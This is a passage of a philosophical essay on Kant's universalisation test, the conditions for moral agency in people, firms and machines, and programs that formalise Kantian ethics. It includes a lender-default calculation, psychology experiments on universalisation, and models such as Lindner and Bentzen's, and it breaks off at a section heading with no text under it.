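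| Share of borrowers who default | Expected return on a loan of 100 | Promised sum she would need to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 110.00 | 100.00 |
| 5% | 104.50 | 105.26 |
| 9.1% | 100.00 | 110.00 |
| 40% | 66.00 | 166.67 |
| 90% | 11.00 | 1,000.00 |
| 100% | 0.00 | no sum is enough |

If 40% of borrowers are lying when they promise to repay, a lender who gives 100 euros for a promise of 110 loses 34 euros on the average loan, and she stops lending. She could demand a promise of 167 euros to break even, but a liar can promise 167 as easily as 110, and the higher sum would drive away honest borrowers first. If every borrower is lying, no promised sum will cover her losses.

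The logical and practical readings also differ in the 40% row. Six in ten borrowers still keep their promises, so promises still exist, but a promise no longer gets anyone a loan on the old terms, which is what matters on Korsgaard's view.

The damage Tom's lie does depends on how many other borrowers default, so the table should not be read as a prediction of it. Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 default. If Tom joins them instead of repaying, her expected return falls from 104.50 to 104.39. She loses his repayment but goes on lending. If 90 were already defaulting, the same lie would take her return from 100.10 to 99.99, and the only lender in town would stop lending. Someone who judged Tom by the likely effects of his lie would therefore have to find out how many others had lied before him.

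Tom knows nothing about the lender's books and reasons the same way in both cases, so Maria's verdict should be the same in both. She is asking whether he could will his maxim while also willing that everyone in his position adopt it. He couldn't, because he relies on other borrowers to repay. As Korsgaard says, the deceit works because other people are honest. John Stuart Mill thought Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting an immoral rule. Consequences do enter the test, since Maria has to work out what would happen if everyone adopted Tom's maxim. But she considers only the consequence that matters to his maxim, which is whether he would still get his money.

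### Reasons the lender could accept

The calculation includes the lender only as someone who stops lending. But the lender, or in Tom's case his friend, is also the person he deceived, and may have her own view of the deception.

Ulgen (2017), in *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, doubts that anyone can settle privately whether a rule holds for everyone. Other people's reasoning counts as much as one's own, so the rule must be "public and shareable", a phrase Ulgen takes from Korsgaard's later work. Ulgen also draws on the Kantian philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that others must be able to follow a principle. They must be able to understand it, and it must guide action by recommending some actions or warning against others.

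Tom's principle of borrowing on a false promise passes the test of shareability if the "others" are people in his position, since any debtor could understand it and act on it. But the friend who lends him the money can't accept it, because the promise wouldn't deceive him if he knew it was a lie. Kant makes this point about the deceived lender at 4:430. A shareable reason therefore has to be one that the people affected by the action could share too.

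The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed this thought into a theory. According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), Scanlon considers an act wrong if it conflicts with any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for general agreement. A person may have good reason to reject a principle because it would make her worse off, but also because it is unfair or takes away her freedom. Tom's friend could object to the lie even if he were so rich that he never missed the money. The victim of a revenge killing could also object, although the killer's method would work perfectly in a world of vengeful people.

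People also ask each other for reasons of this kind. If the friend asks for an explanation and Tom says "I needed the money", Tom has explained only what he wanted. The friend is entitled to demand an answer that he could accept. One can imagine a being that could assess Tom's method by working out exactly when lending would collapse, but had no idea why the friend Tom wronged was entitled to complain. Since others can hold a moral agent to account, it seems right to expect the agent to understand a complaint, as well as to calculate what would happen if everyone behaved in a certain way.

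### What belongs in the maxim

This assumes that Maria has described Tom's maxim correctly. Suppose he says that his principle was to make a lying promise on the seventeenth of March when his name is Tom and he is carrying a red umbrella. Everyone could adopt that principle without any lender noticing. Maria can ask whether he would also have lied on the eighteenth, or without the umbrella. If so, neither detail was part of his reason. Korsgaard makes a similar point about Dietrichson's example when she says that a maxim should include the agent's reason for acting.

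The case is harder when the narrow description is sincere. Imagine a borrower who would never lie for rent but would lie to pay for an operation that one patient in thousands needs. Suppose that if everyone in her circumstances lied, 2% of the lender's customers would default. The expected return in the toy calculation would be 107.80, so lending would continue and her method would still work. She therefore passes the practical test as it stands. Some people will think this is the right answer for someone so desperate. Her lender may disagree, since she has deceived him exactly as Tom deceived his friend. Anyone who wants to condemn her has to appeal to what the lender could accept.

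The opposite problem is that some harmless maxims fail the universalization test. A woman plays tennis on Sundays at ten because her neighbours are at church then and the courts are empty. Her purpose is to play without waiting. If all her neighbours played then too, the courts would be full and she would have to wait, so universal adoption would defeat her purpose, but nobody thinks she is doing anything wrong.

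One reply is that "Sundays at ten" doesn't belong in her maxim, just as Tom's umbrella doesn't belong in his. Her policy is to play when the courts are free, so if the church moved its service, she would change her hour too. Everyone could adopt that policy without defeating it. Korsgaard treats a similar puzzle this way. Not everyone could become a doctor to make a living, but for the person who chooses medicine, it is one instance of a profession with certain features. Korsgaard says that the closer we come to naming the features that person wants, the closer we come to a reason we can test.

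Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) suggest another solution in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but nothing would change if everyone felt free to become one, because everyone already does and most people prefer other work. On this view, Maria should imagine that everyone has permission, then ask how many people would use it.

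This helps the tennis player only if few of her neighbours like tennis. Suppose there are two courts and twenty neighbours who would all love to play on Sundays at ten. If they all felt free to come, she wouldn't get her game, yet there would still be nothing wrong with her playing while they are at church. She differs from Tom in how she depends on other people. Tom needs others to keep a rule that he breaks, and he needs his friend to rely on it. The tennis player only needs her neighbours to be somewhere else, where they have chosen to be, and none of them has a complaint against her. So a thwarted purpose is a sign that somebody may be taking advantage, but Maria must still check whether anybody is. Checking takes judgement, which is one reason programs that apply the test mechanically run into difficulty.

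### What Maria can know about Tom

Maria also can't see Tom's maxim. Tom may be mistaken about his own motives, and she knows far less about them than he does. She can't even see that he never meant to repay the money, which is what makes his promise a lie. If he had meant to repay it and then lost his job, his friend would be waiting for the money just the same.

Still, she often has evidence. Tom may have borrowed from six other people that week, or given his friend a false address. If he had already handed in his notice when he promised to pay from next month's wages, it is hard to believe he meant it. To apply the test, she needs to know his circumstances, what he did and the purpose he did it for, which people usually reveal by how they act. She doesn't need to know whether he acted from vanity or fear of his landlord. When the evidence doesn't settle whether he meant to repay, she can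 still judge that he wronged his friend if he knew he never would.

Maria should be slower to judge Tom's character. When he does repay a loan, his motive is as hidden from her as the merchant's is from his customers. Korsgaard explains that Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* separates duties of justice, which others may enforce, from duties of virtue, which they may not, because no law can make a person hold an end. A court can order Tom to repay two hundred euros but not to respect his friend. Tom can't simply decide to respect his friend either, although he can work at it. The second condition is about assessing actions, so it doesn't require Maria to know anyone's motives. She may be wrong about Tom and still be a moral agent, just as a merchant may be wrong about himself and still be one.

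### Whether people judge by universalising

Psychologists have tested whether people reason this way. Levine and colleagues used what they call threshold problems, where an action harms nobody if a few people do it but everybody if many do. They chose these cases because asking "what if everyone did that?" gives a different answer from other familiar ways of judging.

In the main story, twenty holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, the fish will be fine, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows from talking to the others that none of them will. In one version, they have no interest in it because they have plenty of fish. In the other, all nineteen would like to use it but have decided against it for the sake of the lake. John's hook does no damage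 in either version, and no rule forbids it, so people who judge by actual effects or existing rules should judge him the same way in both.

Of the roughly 600 participants who passed the control questions, 76% thought it acceptable for John to use the hook when nobody else was interested, but only 44% did when everyone was. Participants might have been following the example of the nineteen who abstained. To rule this out, the researchers ran another version in which all the others refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing. In that version, 51% of participants allowed John to use it when more than five users would destroy the fish, compared with 93% when no number of users would do any harm.

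Levine and colleagues describe the judgement with a formula. If *n* is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and U(*n*) is how well things would then go for the group, the probability that someone finds the action acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(*n*)) + β)).

The worse things would go compared with nobody acting, the larger U(0) − U(*n*) becomes and the lower the probability. The number τ measures how strongly this difference affects the judgement, and β measures how strict people are when there is no difference. One of the rival formulas describes a pessimist, who expects everyone interested to act and asks whether one more user would push the total past the threshold. She is like someone who excuses Tom's lie unless it happens to be the one that ruins the lender. This formula predicts that objections will be strongest near the threshold and fade once the fish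 would be lost anyway, but participants kept objecting well past that point.

One of the studies bears on Korsgaard's reading. In the fishing story, universal use of the hook defeats John's own purpose and also harms everyone else, so the story can't show which of these effects people care about. The researchers instead gave John a tour boat and a new motor oil that raises his profits. If all the fishermen used the oil too, it would kill the fish, but John's tours would do as well as ever. On Korsgaard's practical reading he passes, since his method would still serve his aim. Participants nevertheless treated him much like the fisherman. About 71% accepted his use of the oil when nobody else was interested in it, and about 42% when everyone was. In a separate group, hardly anyone thought John's own goal would suffer.

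This is evidence about how people think, and Kant's test could be correct even if nobody used it. But it suggests that people who ask "what if everyone did that?" are thinking of everyone who would have to live with the result. Their question is closer to asking what the others could accept than to asking whether John would frustrate his own aim.

Not everyone reasons this way. In a further study, participants judged John repeatedly as the number of interested people changed. More than half (55%) always allowed him to use the hook and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, and their approval fell mainly where the fish would start to die. These figures leave out people who failed the control questions, who made up half of the 700 recruits in this study and 39% in the first fishing study. Excluding them made sense, because the results mean nothing unless participants believed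 that no one else would use the hook. But the percentages therefore describe careful readers of an artificial story.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people reach this kind of reasoning only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy. Levine and colleagues told children between four and eleven about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were less likely to allow it if all the other children wanted stones too, but the effect was small. Of the children who heard both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed in the expected direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

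Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) later extended the idea to queues in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*. They showed people short clips of eight characters queuing for water, in which one leaves the line and heads straight for the source. On some of the 39 maps, all eight could have done the same without trouble, while on others they would have jammed a narrow path. Unlike the fishing story, the clips didn't explain what would happen if everyone acted alike, so participants had to work it out. The researchers simulated what would happen, and their results helped to predict people's moral judgements even after they accounted for the benefits and harms the queue-jumper actually caused. Including the simulated results raised the correlation between predicted and actual judgements from 0.84 to 0.89.

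By their count, 64% of participants gave weight to universalisation, far more than in the fishing study. But the two figures measure different things. A person can give some weight to what would happen if everyone left the queue while caring more about who was delayed. Le Pargneux describes another queuing study, by Awad and colleagues (2024), set in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom. The researchers asked how bad it would be if people could always jump the queue in such circumstances, and the answers correlated with disapproval more closely than any other consideration they asked about.

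The second condition, like the first, requires only an ability, so moral agents need not universalise every time they judge someone. If they had to, many of these participants would not qualify. When Levine and colleagues offered participants several explanations of why an action was wrong in threshold problems, they accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77% of responses. Evidently many more people can follow this reasoning than use it unprompted.

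Some evidence also suggests that people imagine what others would agree to. Le Pargneux reports experiments in which a stranger offers someone money, such as a million dollars, to paint a neighbour's house blue without asking. Participants were more willing to allow this when the sum was large enough to compensate the neighbour, and when the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably have said yes. But the imagined agreements are not always between equals. In another set of studies, two people could both benefit if either did something unpleasant, such as letting a colleague get out first from a shared taxi. Participants' moral judgements tended to favour whichever person had the better alternative or less to lose. Actual bargaining may favour the same person, but the colleague who always gets home second could fairly ask why that should determine what she owes.

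## Whether the two conditions are enough for moral agency

If the two conditions together describe moral agency, every moral agent should meet both, and anything that meets both should be a moral agent. It should also be possible to meet either condition without the other, or one of them would be redundant. Imaginary cases can help test these claims, and Kant's later writings give reasons to doubt that meeting both conditions is enough.

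### Cases that meet both, one or neither

| | Can assess others who act for the same aim | Cannot assess them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Can ask whether its own aim is worth pursuing** | Maria; Kant's ten-year-old, within limits | An islander who cannot conceive of other agents |
| **Cannot ask this** | An umpire that could do nothing but umpire (in part) | A thermostat; a newborn |

The example of the ten-year-old comes from the *Critique of Practical Reason* (5:155–156). Kant suggests telling a boy of that age about an honest man whom powerful people pressure to help slander an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn when Henry VIII accused her. The man refuses gifts and high rank. Then his friends threaten to abandon him, his relatives to disinherit him, and his prince to take his freedom and his life, while his own family begs him to give in. Kant expects the boy to move from approval to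 admiration to veneration, and to wish he could be such a man, though not in such a situation.

The boy also wants to keep his friends and stay out of trouble, so he is judging someone who shared his aims and was ready to give them up. He can question his own aims too, such as getting even with his brother. So he meets both conditions, yet most people would hold him accountable for less than an adult. They might blame him for hitting his brother but not for signing a bad contract. Both abilities develop gradually, and accountability seems to grow with them.

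Nothing can fully meet the second condition without meeting the first, because a being has to know its own aim before it can recognise that someone else is acting for the same one. It can still assess how others pursue an aim it doesn't share, as a tennis umpire does when he judges two players who both want to win, although he has no stake in the result. As a person, the umpire meets both conditions, since he knows why he took the job and can judge other umpires. But an umpire that could do nothing except judge players would have no aim of its own to question. It could judge every piece of gamesmanship correctly, and so have much of the skill that the second condition calls for, but it could never discover that its verdict on a player applied to itself.

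Someone can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose an islander has grown up alone. He can ask whether a dry hut is worth a week's work, and sometimes he decides that it isn't. When a boat brings other people, he can see them only as moving obstacles, so he can't judge those who act for the same aim as he does.

On Kant's account, moral agency requires the ability to judge others as well as the ability to know one's own aim. The islander has no idea of another rational being, so he can't ask whether every rational being could act on his maxim. He can't ask this even about a maxim that concerns only how he treats himself, so he isn't a moral agent even with respect to duties to oneself, which Kant says must exist if there are to be any duties at all (6:417). A woman shipwrecked as an adult differs from the islander because she keeps her ability to judge others while nobody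 is there to judge.

### Rational beings without morality

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant separates being rational from being accountable. He distinguishes three predispositions in human nature (6:26). Animality belongs to us as living beings, humanity as rational beings, and personality as beings that are both rational and accountable. "Humanity" here covers reason in the service of self-love, a narrower sense than in the formula of humanity.

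In a note on the same page, Kant explains why accountability needs a predisposition of its own. He writes that even the most rational being in the world might need incentives that come from the objects of its inclinations. It could reason perfectly about how to satisfy as many of its inclinations as possible without ever suspecting that an unconditional moral law exists. He adds that no amount of clever reasoning would lead us to the law if it were not given within us.

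A landowner might want a second house, ask whether it is worth having, and decide against it because the upkeep would spoil her summers. If her neighbour then bought one, she might judge that he had made a mistake, and that she would have made the same mistake in his place. This comparison requires no morality. Kant says at 6:27 that self-love makes us compare ourselves with others, since we judge ourselves happy or unhappy only by comparison. The landowner would meet both conditions as they stand, but Kant would not hold her accountable, because he thinks only the moral law makes us aware of being accountable.

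Kant says only that, as far as we can see, accountability does not follow from having reason. This is weaker than saying that such landowners could exist. Korsgaard would probably dispute even the weaker claim, because she thinks anyone who keeps asking whether an aim is worth pursuing will end up committed to valuing the capacity to ask, in others as well as in themselves. If she is right, the landowner stopped asking too soon. But her view needs an argument, and Kant had apparently stopped relying on such an argument.

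*Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) has an example that involves a group. At 8:366 Kant says that even a nation of devils could set up a state, provided they were intelligent. They all need general laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt itself. They have to design a constitution under which these private inclinations hold one another in check, so that the devils behave in public as if they had no such inclinations.

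Suppose the devils want to keep their property. Each of them can work out that if everyone stole, nobody would keep anything, which is close to the test that Korsgaard finds in Kant. They therefore pass a law. When the watchman catches a devil that has stolen 100 coins, it must return them and pay a fine of 500. If *p* is the probability that he catches it, the average gain from a theft is

100(1 − *p*) − 500*p* = 100 − 600*p*.

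Theft pays when *p* is below one sixth. On a clear night the watchman catches one thief in five, so a theft loses 20 coins on average, and the devils leave each other's property alone. On a foggy night he catches one in ten, so a theft gains 40 coins on average, and they steal. Their opinion of thieves doesn't change with the weather, and even in the fog each of them wants the watchman to catch the others.

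Kant does not say whether his devils are moral agents. If they know that stealing is wrong and do it anyway, they are wicked, and one could blame them as one blames Tom. If, like the landowner, they don't know that it is wrong, they are only dangerous. One can't tell from their laws which is true, since they would pass the same laws in either case.

### Judgements that can override an aim

An agent meets the second condition in the moral sense only if its judgement of others can override its own aim. A devil's low opinion of thieves gives it a reason to call the watchman, but no reason not to steal an unguarded purse itself. Maria's judgement that Tom wronged his lender, by contrast, can stop her from doing the same to a trusting friend when she is short of money, even if she then pays her rent late.

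The assessment need not stop the agent every time. Tom cheats his friend even though he would condemn a flatmate who cheated him, but he could have let that judgement stop him. Kant describes a man whose prince threatens to execute him unless he gives false testimony against someone honourable (5:30). The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but Kant thinks he must admit that he could. Kant's ten-year-old hasn't faced such a choice, and he risks nothing by admiring the honest man. He will face one when his classmates want him to blame a smaller boy for a window they broke.

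Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a similar requirement called regulative control. A moral agent must be able to change its decisions in response to moral reasons, and it would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. For example, someone dividing money between two people might change the shares after learning that one had stolen from the other.

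The devils change their behaviour too, but only when the odds change. We can test what moves an agent by holding the odds fixed and varying what makes the action wrong. Suppose a purse with 100 coins lies on a path where nobody is watching. In one case its owner threw it away, and in the other she dropped it and will come back for it. A devil takes the purse in both cases. A person may do the same, but whether the owner threw the purse away or dropped it can matter to their decision.

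A mechanism that blocks an aim is not always enough for moral agency. Suppose a curse freezes a devil's hand whenever the devil is about to take something it would condemn another devil for taking. Its judgement now prevents theft, but the devil would lift the curse if it could. Maria, by contrast, takes her judgement of Tom as a reason to stop.

### Respect for the moral law

According to Kant, respect makes this possible in human beings. He describes personality at 6:27 as the capacity to respect the moral law as a sufficient incentive in itself. Dieter Schönecker goes further in his chapter of Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that computers cannot have practical reason because it requires moral feeling.

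Schönecker thinks that respect is how someone recognises a duty, as well as what moves her to do it. People often give respect only the second role. He separates what the law requires, which we find out by reasoning and universalising, from the fact that it binds us. Kant says that nobody can prove the law's validity by a deduction (5:47), and he calls our awareness of the law a "fact of reason" (5:31). On Schönecker's reading, we have this awareness through the feeling of respect. He cites Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* that I recognise with respect what I immediately recognise as a law for me.

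Schönecker applies this to machines using a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A scientist knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red, which no physical fact had taught her. Schönecker argues that there is also something it is like to have a feeling, but nothing it is like to be a computer. A computer might therefore run a universalisation test and act in conformity with duty, but it could not feel respect, and so could not understand the moral law as a command.

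His case rests almost entirely on feeling, because he declines to rely on two other Kantian arguments. The first is that computers only follow rules, whereas applying a rule takes judgement, for which there can't always be a further rule. But he suspects that what we call judgement may be a quick, unconscious weighing that also follows rules. The second is that thinking requires a self-conscious "I", but he suggests that a control unit might combine contents without being aware of itself.

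Semler replies that the scientist in the colour example surely has the concept of red before she leaves the room, even though she has never seen red. By the same reasoning, a being without moral feelings could have the concept of wrongness and use it correctly.

Schönecker could answer that the scientist can rely on instruments, or on other people, to find out which things are red. A being without respect could likewise learn from other people what they feel bound to do. But if nobody can prove that the law binds, this being would have only their word that the law binds it too. If it followed the law, it would be deferring to them, so its will would be heteronomous. This seems to be the best part of Schönecker's case, although it depends on his reading of the fact of reason.

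Schönecker also raises a difficulty for his own argument. On Kant's view, God has no inclinations that could conflict with duty, and Kant says that one can't attribute respect to such a being (5:76), so practical reason must be possible without moral feeling. Schönecker replies that a holy being at least has a will, whereas a computer wills nothing, because its states are not about anything. He concedes that it is hard to explain how a holy will acts for the sake of the law without feeling. His reply also changes the argument, since the computer's defect is now that it has no will. Still, the exception matters little for ordinary agents like Maria, who, unlike God, have to override aims. The same would be true of any machine whose aims might conflict with its duties.

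Schönecker admits that machines might come to have feelings, if minds evolved out of matter. He thinks it very unlikely, because even a single living cell is extremely complex, and he sees no more reason to attribute a mind to a computer than to a sewing machine. This judgement depends on how complex computers are, so more complex computers could undermine it. He adds that even a feeling computer could not feel respect, since respect comes from reason, and reason is not a natural object. But a human brain is a natural object too, and Nelson's point about the crow, that on Kant's view we can't know what lies behind its appearance, also applies to a machine.

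### Whether a moral agent needs an inner life

Others require moral agents to have an inner life, not only the feeling of respect. Vinit Haksar's *Moral agents* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) presents this requirement as part of the Kantian view. He explains that we admire moral agents because they can rise above their feelings by an effort of will, and that we can make sense of such an effort only from the inside, as the person resisting temptation. On this view, robots, corporations and states have no such inner standpoint, even if they work as rational systems. A computer's solution to a difficult mathematical problem may be ingenious, but it isn't heroic.

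This explains moral credit better than it explains moral agency. Kant's prudent merchant charges fair prices without any struggle, but he is still accountable for them. Haksar discusses relatives who rescue you from a burning house out of affection. He says Kantians would deny that the relatives were exercising their moral agency at that moment. But you could have blamed them if they had left you there, so they were moral agents whether or not they had a temptation to overcome.

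Kendy Hess rejects the requirement in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018), where she argues that firms can be Kantian moral agents even though they lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning there is nothing it is like to be a firm. She concludes that firms can satisfy three increasingly demanding accounts of Kantian moral agency. Among other things, she thinks a firm can act on universalisable principles, give itself those principles, and treat humanity, including its own, as an end in itself.

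Suppose a flour company condemns a rival for selling mouldy flour, then finds the same mould in its own silos. The company's rules require a recall, and it recalls the flour even though this will wipe out the year's profit. The rule and the aim of making a profit may both be older than anyone on the board. If, under the company's procedures, its judgement of the rival counts as a reason for its own recall, the company has something like an assessment that overrides an aim.

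According to LeBar (2019), Hess and Gunnar Björnsson hold that a full moral agent must be capable of guilt and indignation, as well as of recognising and acting on moral considerations. They also accept that the firm itself must have these capacities, and that it is not enough for its employees to have them. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom considers the related objection that a company can't deserve credit for doing right, because deserving credit requires goodwill and goodwill involves feeling. Rozeboom replies with a functionalist account, which explains such motives by the part they play in guiding what a company does.

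Someone who thinks moral agency requires an inner life can reply that people designed the recall rule, perhaps because the thought of poisoning someone horrified them. Semler acknowledges that firms have conscious members. The example therefore suggests that a moral agent need not itself be conscious, but not that moral agents could exist if nothing were conscious.

Semler argues for the stronger claim using the example of a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie hurts someone, explains why that was wrong and offers compensation. It knows that people in pain want the pain to stop, and it can reason about what they are going through. Semler doesn't see why it must also know what pain feels like to be held responsible. After all, we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even if we can't imagine its suffering.

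But we do know what our own pain is like, and the philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks we are competent moral agents because we have some such acquaintance with pleasure and pain. Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious, and that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have put the burden of proof on her opponents. She also grants that her argument won't persuade those who think responsibility depends on emotions.

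Semler counts Kantians as allies on motivation because they hold that people should follow the moral law independently of their desires and feelings. That is true of inclinations such as sympathy and fear, but not of respect, which is also a feeling. Kant describes respect partly by its effects, such as striking down our self-conceit (5:73). A firm or a zombie could have respect if it consists only in producing those effects, but not if it must also be felt. Kant had little reason to separate the effects from the feeling, since they occur together in human beings.

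The second condition, even in its moral sense, concerns only what an assessment can do, so it does not require consciousness. Anyone who leaves consciousness out still has to explain why the moral law would matter to a being that felt nothing. Semler gives her nonconscious agent a desire to do what is right. A Kantian will ask what happens if the agent loses that desire, because a categorical imperative is supposed to bind the agent with or without it.

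### A standard that requires neither condition

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders avoid the question of consciousness with what they call "mind-less morality". *Digital me ontology and ethics* (Kocarev and Koteska, 2020) summarises the three conditions that Floridi and Sanders proposed in 2004. An agent must interact with its environment. It must be independent, meaning that it can change itself and its interactions without an immediate outside influence. It must also be adaptable, meaning that its interactions can change how it makes those changes.

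A thermostat that learns a tenant's habits arguably satisfies all three. It responds to the room's temperature, turns on the heating at six in the morning without anyone touching it, and changes its timetable if the tenant keeps turning the heating down. It can also do harm, since a cold flat can kill a frail tenant. But it is autonomous only in the engineer's sense, not in Kant's. It can't ask whether warmth is worth pursuing, and it doesn't judge the other thermostats in the building.

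Floridi and Sanders make the verdict depend on a "level of abstraction", meaning the features of a system that an observer chooses to consider. The tenant sees a device that changes how it behaves, while an engineer who reads its program sees fixed rules for updating a timetable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference to argue against them. It considers an artificial agent controlled by a table that nothing can modify. A user may not notice how this agent differs from a human one, but its designer can. The paper concludes that the agent is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour.

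The disagreement is partly about words. Floridi and Sanders do not require an agent to be responsible in order to count as moral. They want to describe a machine as a source of good or harm without first settling whether it has a mind, which is useful for deciding what to monitor, repair or switch off. Semler calls such accounts highly revisionary, and they do leave out what people usually want from someone they hold to account. If the tenant's flat freezes, his daughter can replace the thermostat, but she may also want an apology, which only the landlord can give.

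## Programs that apply Kant's test to actions

When Maria asks what would happen if everyone short of money made a lying promise, part of her work looks like calculation. Over the past twenty years, several philosophers and computer scientists have tried to program computers to do this work.

### Powers's three ways to find a contradiction

The philosopher Thomas Powers made an early proposal in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006). Singh (2022) explains in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that Kant's ethics appealed to Powers because it emphasises formal rules, which computers generally handle well.

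A programmer can turn a maxim into a rule by replacing the person in it with a variable. Tom's maxim becomes "for every person x, if x is short of money, x makes a lying promise in order to get some". The computer adds this rule to the facts it already has and checks whether they are all consistent. If they aren't, it classifies the action as forbidden.

Powers considers three versions of this check. The first, which he calls mere consistency, deduces actions directly from facts. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* he worries that this test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves, such as "borrow the money and don't borrow it". The rule about lying promises doesn't contradict itself. A contradiction appears only if the computer is also given the facts that lenders stop trusting people when everyone lies and that nobody gets a loan without trust.

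The second version adds common sense of this kind, most of which has exceptions. A lender normally believes a borrower, but not after she finds out he gave a false address. In ordinary logic, learning a new fact never cancels a conclusion that followed from the old ones. Powers therefore looks to nonmonotonic logic, which allows a reasoner to withdraw conclusions.

In the third version, ethical deliberation resembles belief revision, in which someone who accepts a new claim gives up whatever conflicts with it. For example, if Tom plans to keep borrowing from friends who trust him and then tries to accept a world in which everyone in need lies, he has to give up one of the two.

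Powers only sketched these ideas, and Lindner and Bentzen (2018) point out in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* that he supplied neither a detailed formalisation nor a working program. Powers also recognised that a machine would need some way to tell which circumstances belong in a maxim, which is the problem Maria faced in the example of Tom's red umbrella.

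### Hooker and Kim's generalisation principle

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, state the test in terms of reasons. Their generalisation principle requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons for acting are "consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons takes the same action". They derive this from the idea that whether a reason justifies an action can't depend on who has the reason, so if convenience justifies one person's lie, it also justifies everyone else's.

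One way to apply Kant's test to a machine is to treat its instructions as if-then rules and read the "if" part as the reason for the action. Suppose the designer of a self-driving ambulance wants to move patients faster even when there is no emergency. She writes a separate instruction for each trip, such as "if a patient is going from the clinic to the station between nine and ten, and the siren would save time, use it and take the ring road". Every ambulance could follow that one instruction without other drivers noticing.

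But the designer wrote each of these instructions because the siren saves time. Hooker and Kim therefore test the general plan behind them, which is to use the siren whenever it saves time. The plan fails because if every ambulance followed it, drivers would start to ignore sirens, and sirens would no longer save time.

The test is harder to apply if a neural network controls when to use the siren. The "if" part of the rule is then "if the network outputs 'use the siren'", and the designer has to find out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network's output. Hooker and Kim also say that a network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. They compare it to a bad memory that makes someone avoid a bridge without thinking about why. To be autonomous in their sense, a machine would have to come up with its own reasons and test them.

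They conclude that a truly autonomous machine cannot be unethical. They argue that someone who acts unethically has incoherent reasons, which can't explain behaviour as an action, so unethical behaviour is not action at all. This goes too far. If Tom's lie was not an action, it is hard to see what his friend could blame him for. Kant also thought that even a scoundrel knows the authority of the law he breaks. A designer can still use the generalisation principle without accepting this theory of action.

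### Modelling who is used and who benefits

The generalisation principle concerns other people who act for the same reasons. Lindner and Bentzen instead formalised the formula of humanity, which they read as requiring that anyone an action treats as a means must also benefit from its goals. They say they want to contribute to machine ethics, not to find the correct interpretation of Kant.

They represent each situation with what they call a Kantian causal agency model, which has eight components. In their example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how pleased Alice is.

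| Component | In the example |
| --- | --- |
| Actions | Bob gives the flowers |
| Background conditions | none |
| Consequences | Alice is happy; Celia is happy |
| Causal rules | the flowers make Alice happy; Alice's happiness makes Celia happy |
| Goals of each action | Celia is happy |
| People who count morally | Bob, Alice and Celia |
| Effects on people, good or bad | Alice's happiness is good for Alice, and Celia's for Celia |
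| Situations to consider | the one in which Bob gives the flowers |

An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals is good for her and none is bad for her. On the first reading of "means", an action treats her as a means if it brings about something that affects her and is needed to achieve a goal. Bob gives Alice a gift because her happiness will make Celia happy. He treats Alice as a means, because her happiness affects her and Celia would not be happy without it. He doesn't treat Alice as an end, because his only goal is Celia's happiness, which does nothing for Alice in this model. The program therefore forbids the gift, although it harms nobody. If Bob also wants Alice to be happy, the user adds this to his goals and the program permits the gift.

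The second reading is stricter because it counts anyone affected by a direct consequence of the action. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) apply both readings to the trolley problem, in which a tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. The first reading permits diverting the tram because the death of the one person is not what saves the five. The second forbids it because diverting the tram directly affects that person, who gains nothing from the goal. Both readings permit doing nothing. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

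Even the first reading is demanding. They admit that a taxi passenger would have to count the driver's earnings among her goals. But the model is also too lenient. It permits Bob to have his leg amputated to survive, because the goal is good for him even though the operation is bad for him. Since nothing in the model represents consent, it would equally permit a surgeon to cut off Bob's leg while he was refusing the operation. Nor can it represent the complaint Tom's friend could make, that he never agreed to what Tom was really doing.

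These readings are meant for what Kant calls strict duties. Wide duties, such as helping others, need a further rule. If Alice is drowning and Bob walks past, he isn't using her for anything, so both readings permit this. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add a "meritorious principle", which selects a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. The principle correctly requires Bob to rescue Alice, but it leaves him free to choose only when two actions tie, whereas people usually have some freedom about how much to help.

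Lindner and Bentzen say that they can't handle another of Kant's examples, a man who neglects his talents. Suppose Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy himself. His laziness doesn't use anyone as a means. Both ways of life have goals that benefit only Bob, so the meritorious principle doesn't favor either. They could add people who would enjoy his paintings to the model, but Kant regards developing one's talents as a duty to oneself, so the program would reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Kant says that a rational being necessarily wants its capacities to develop, and a model that records only whether things are good or bad for people can't represent that claim.

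### Proving that a lie is wrong

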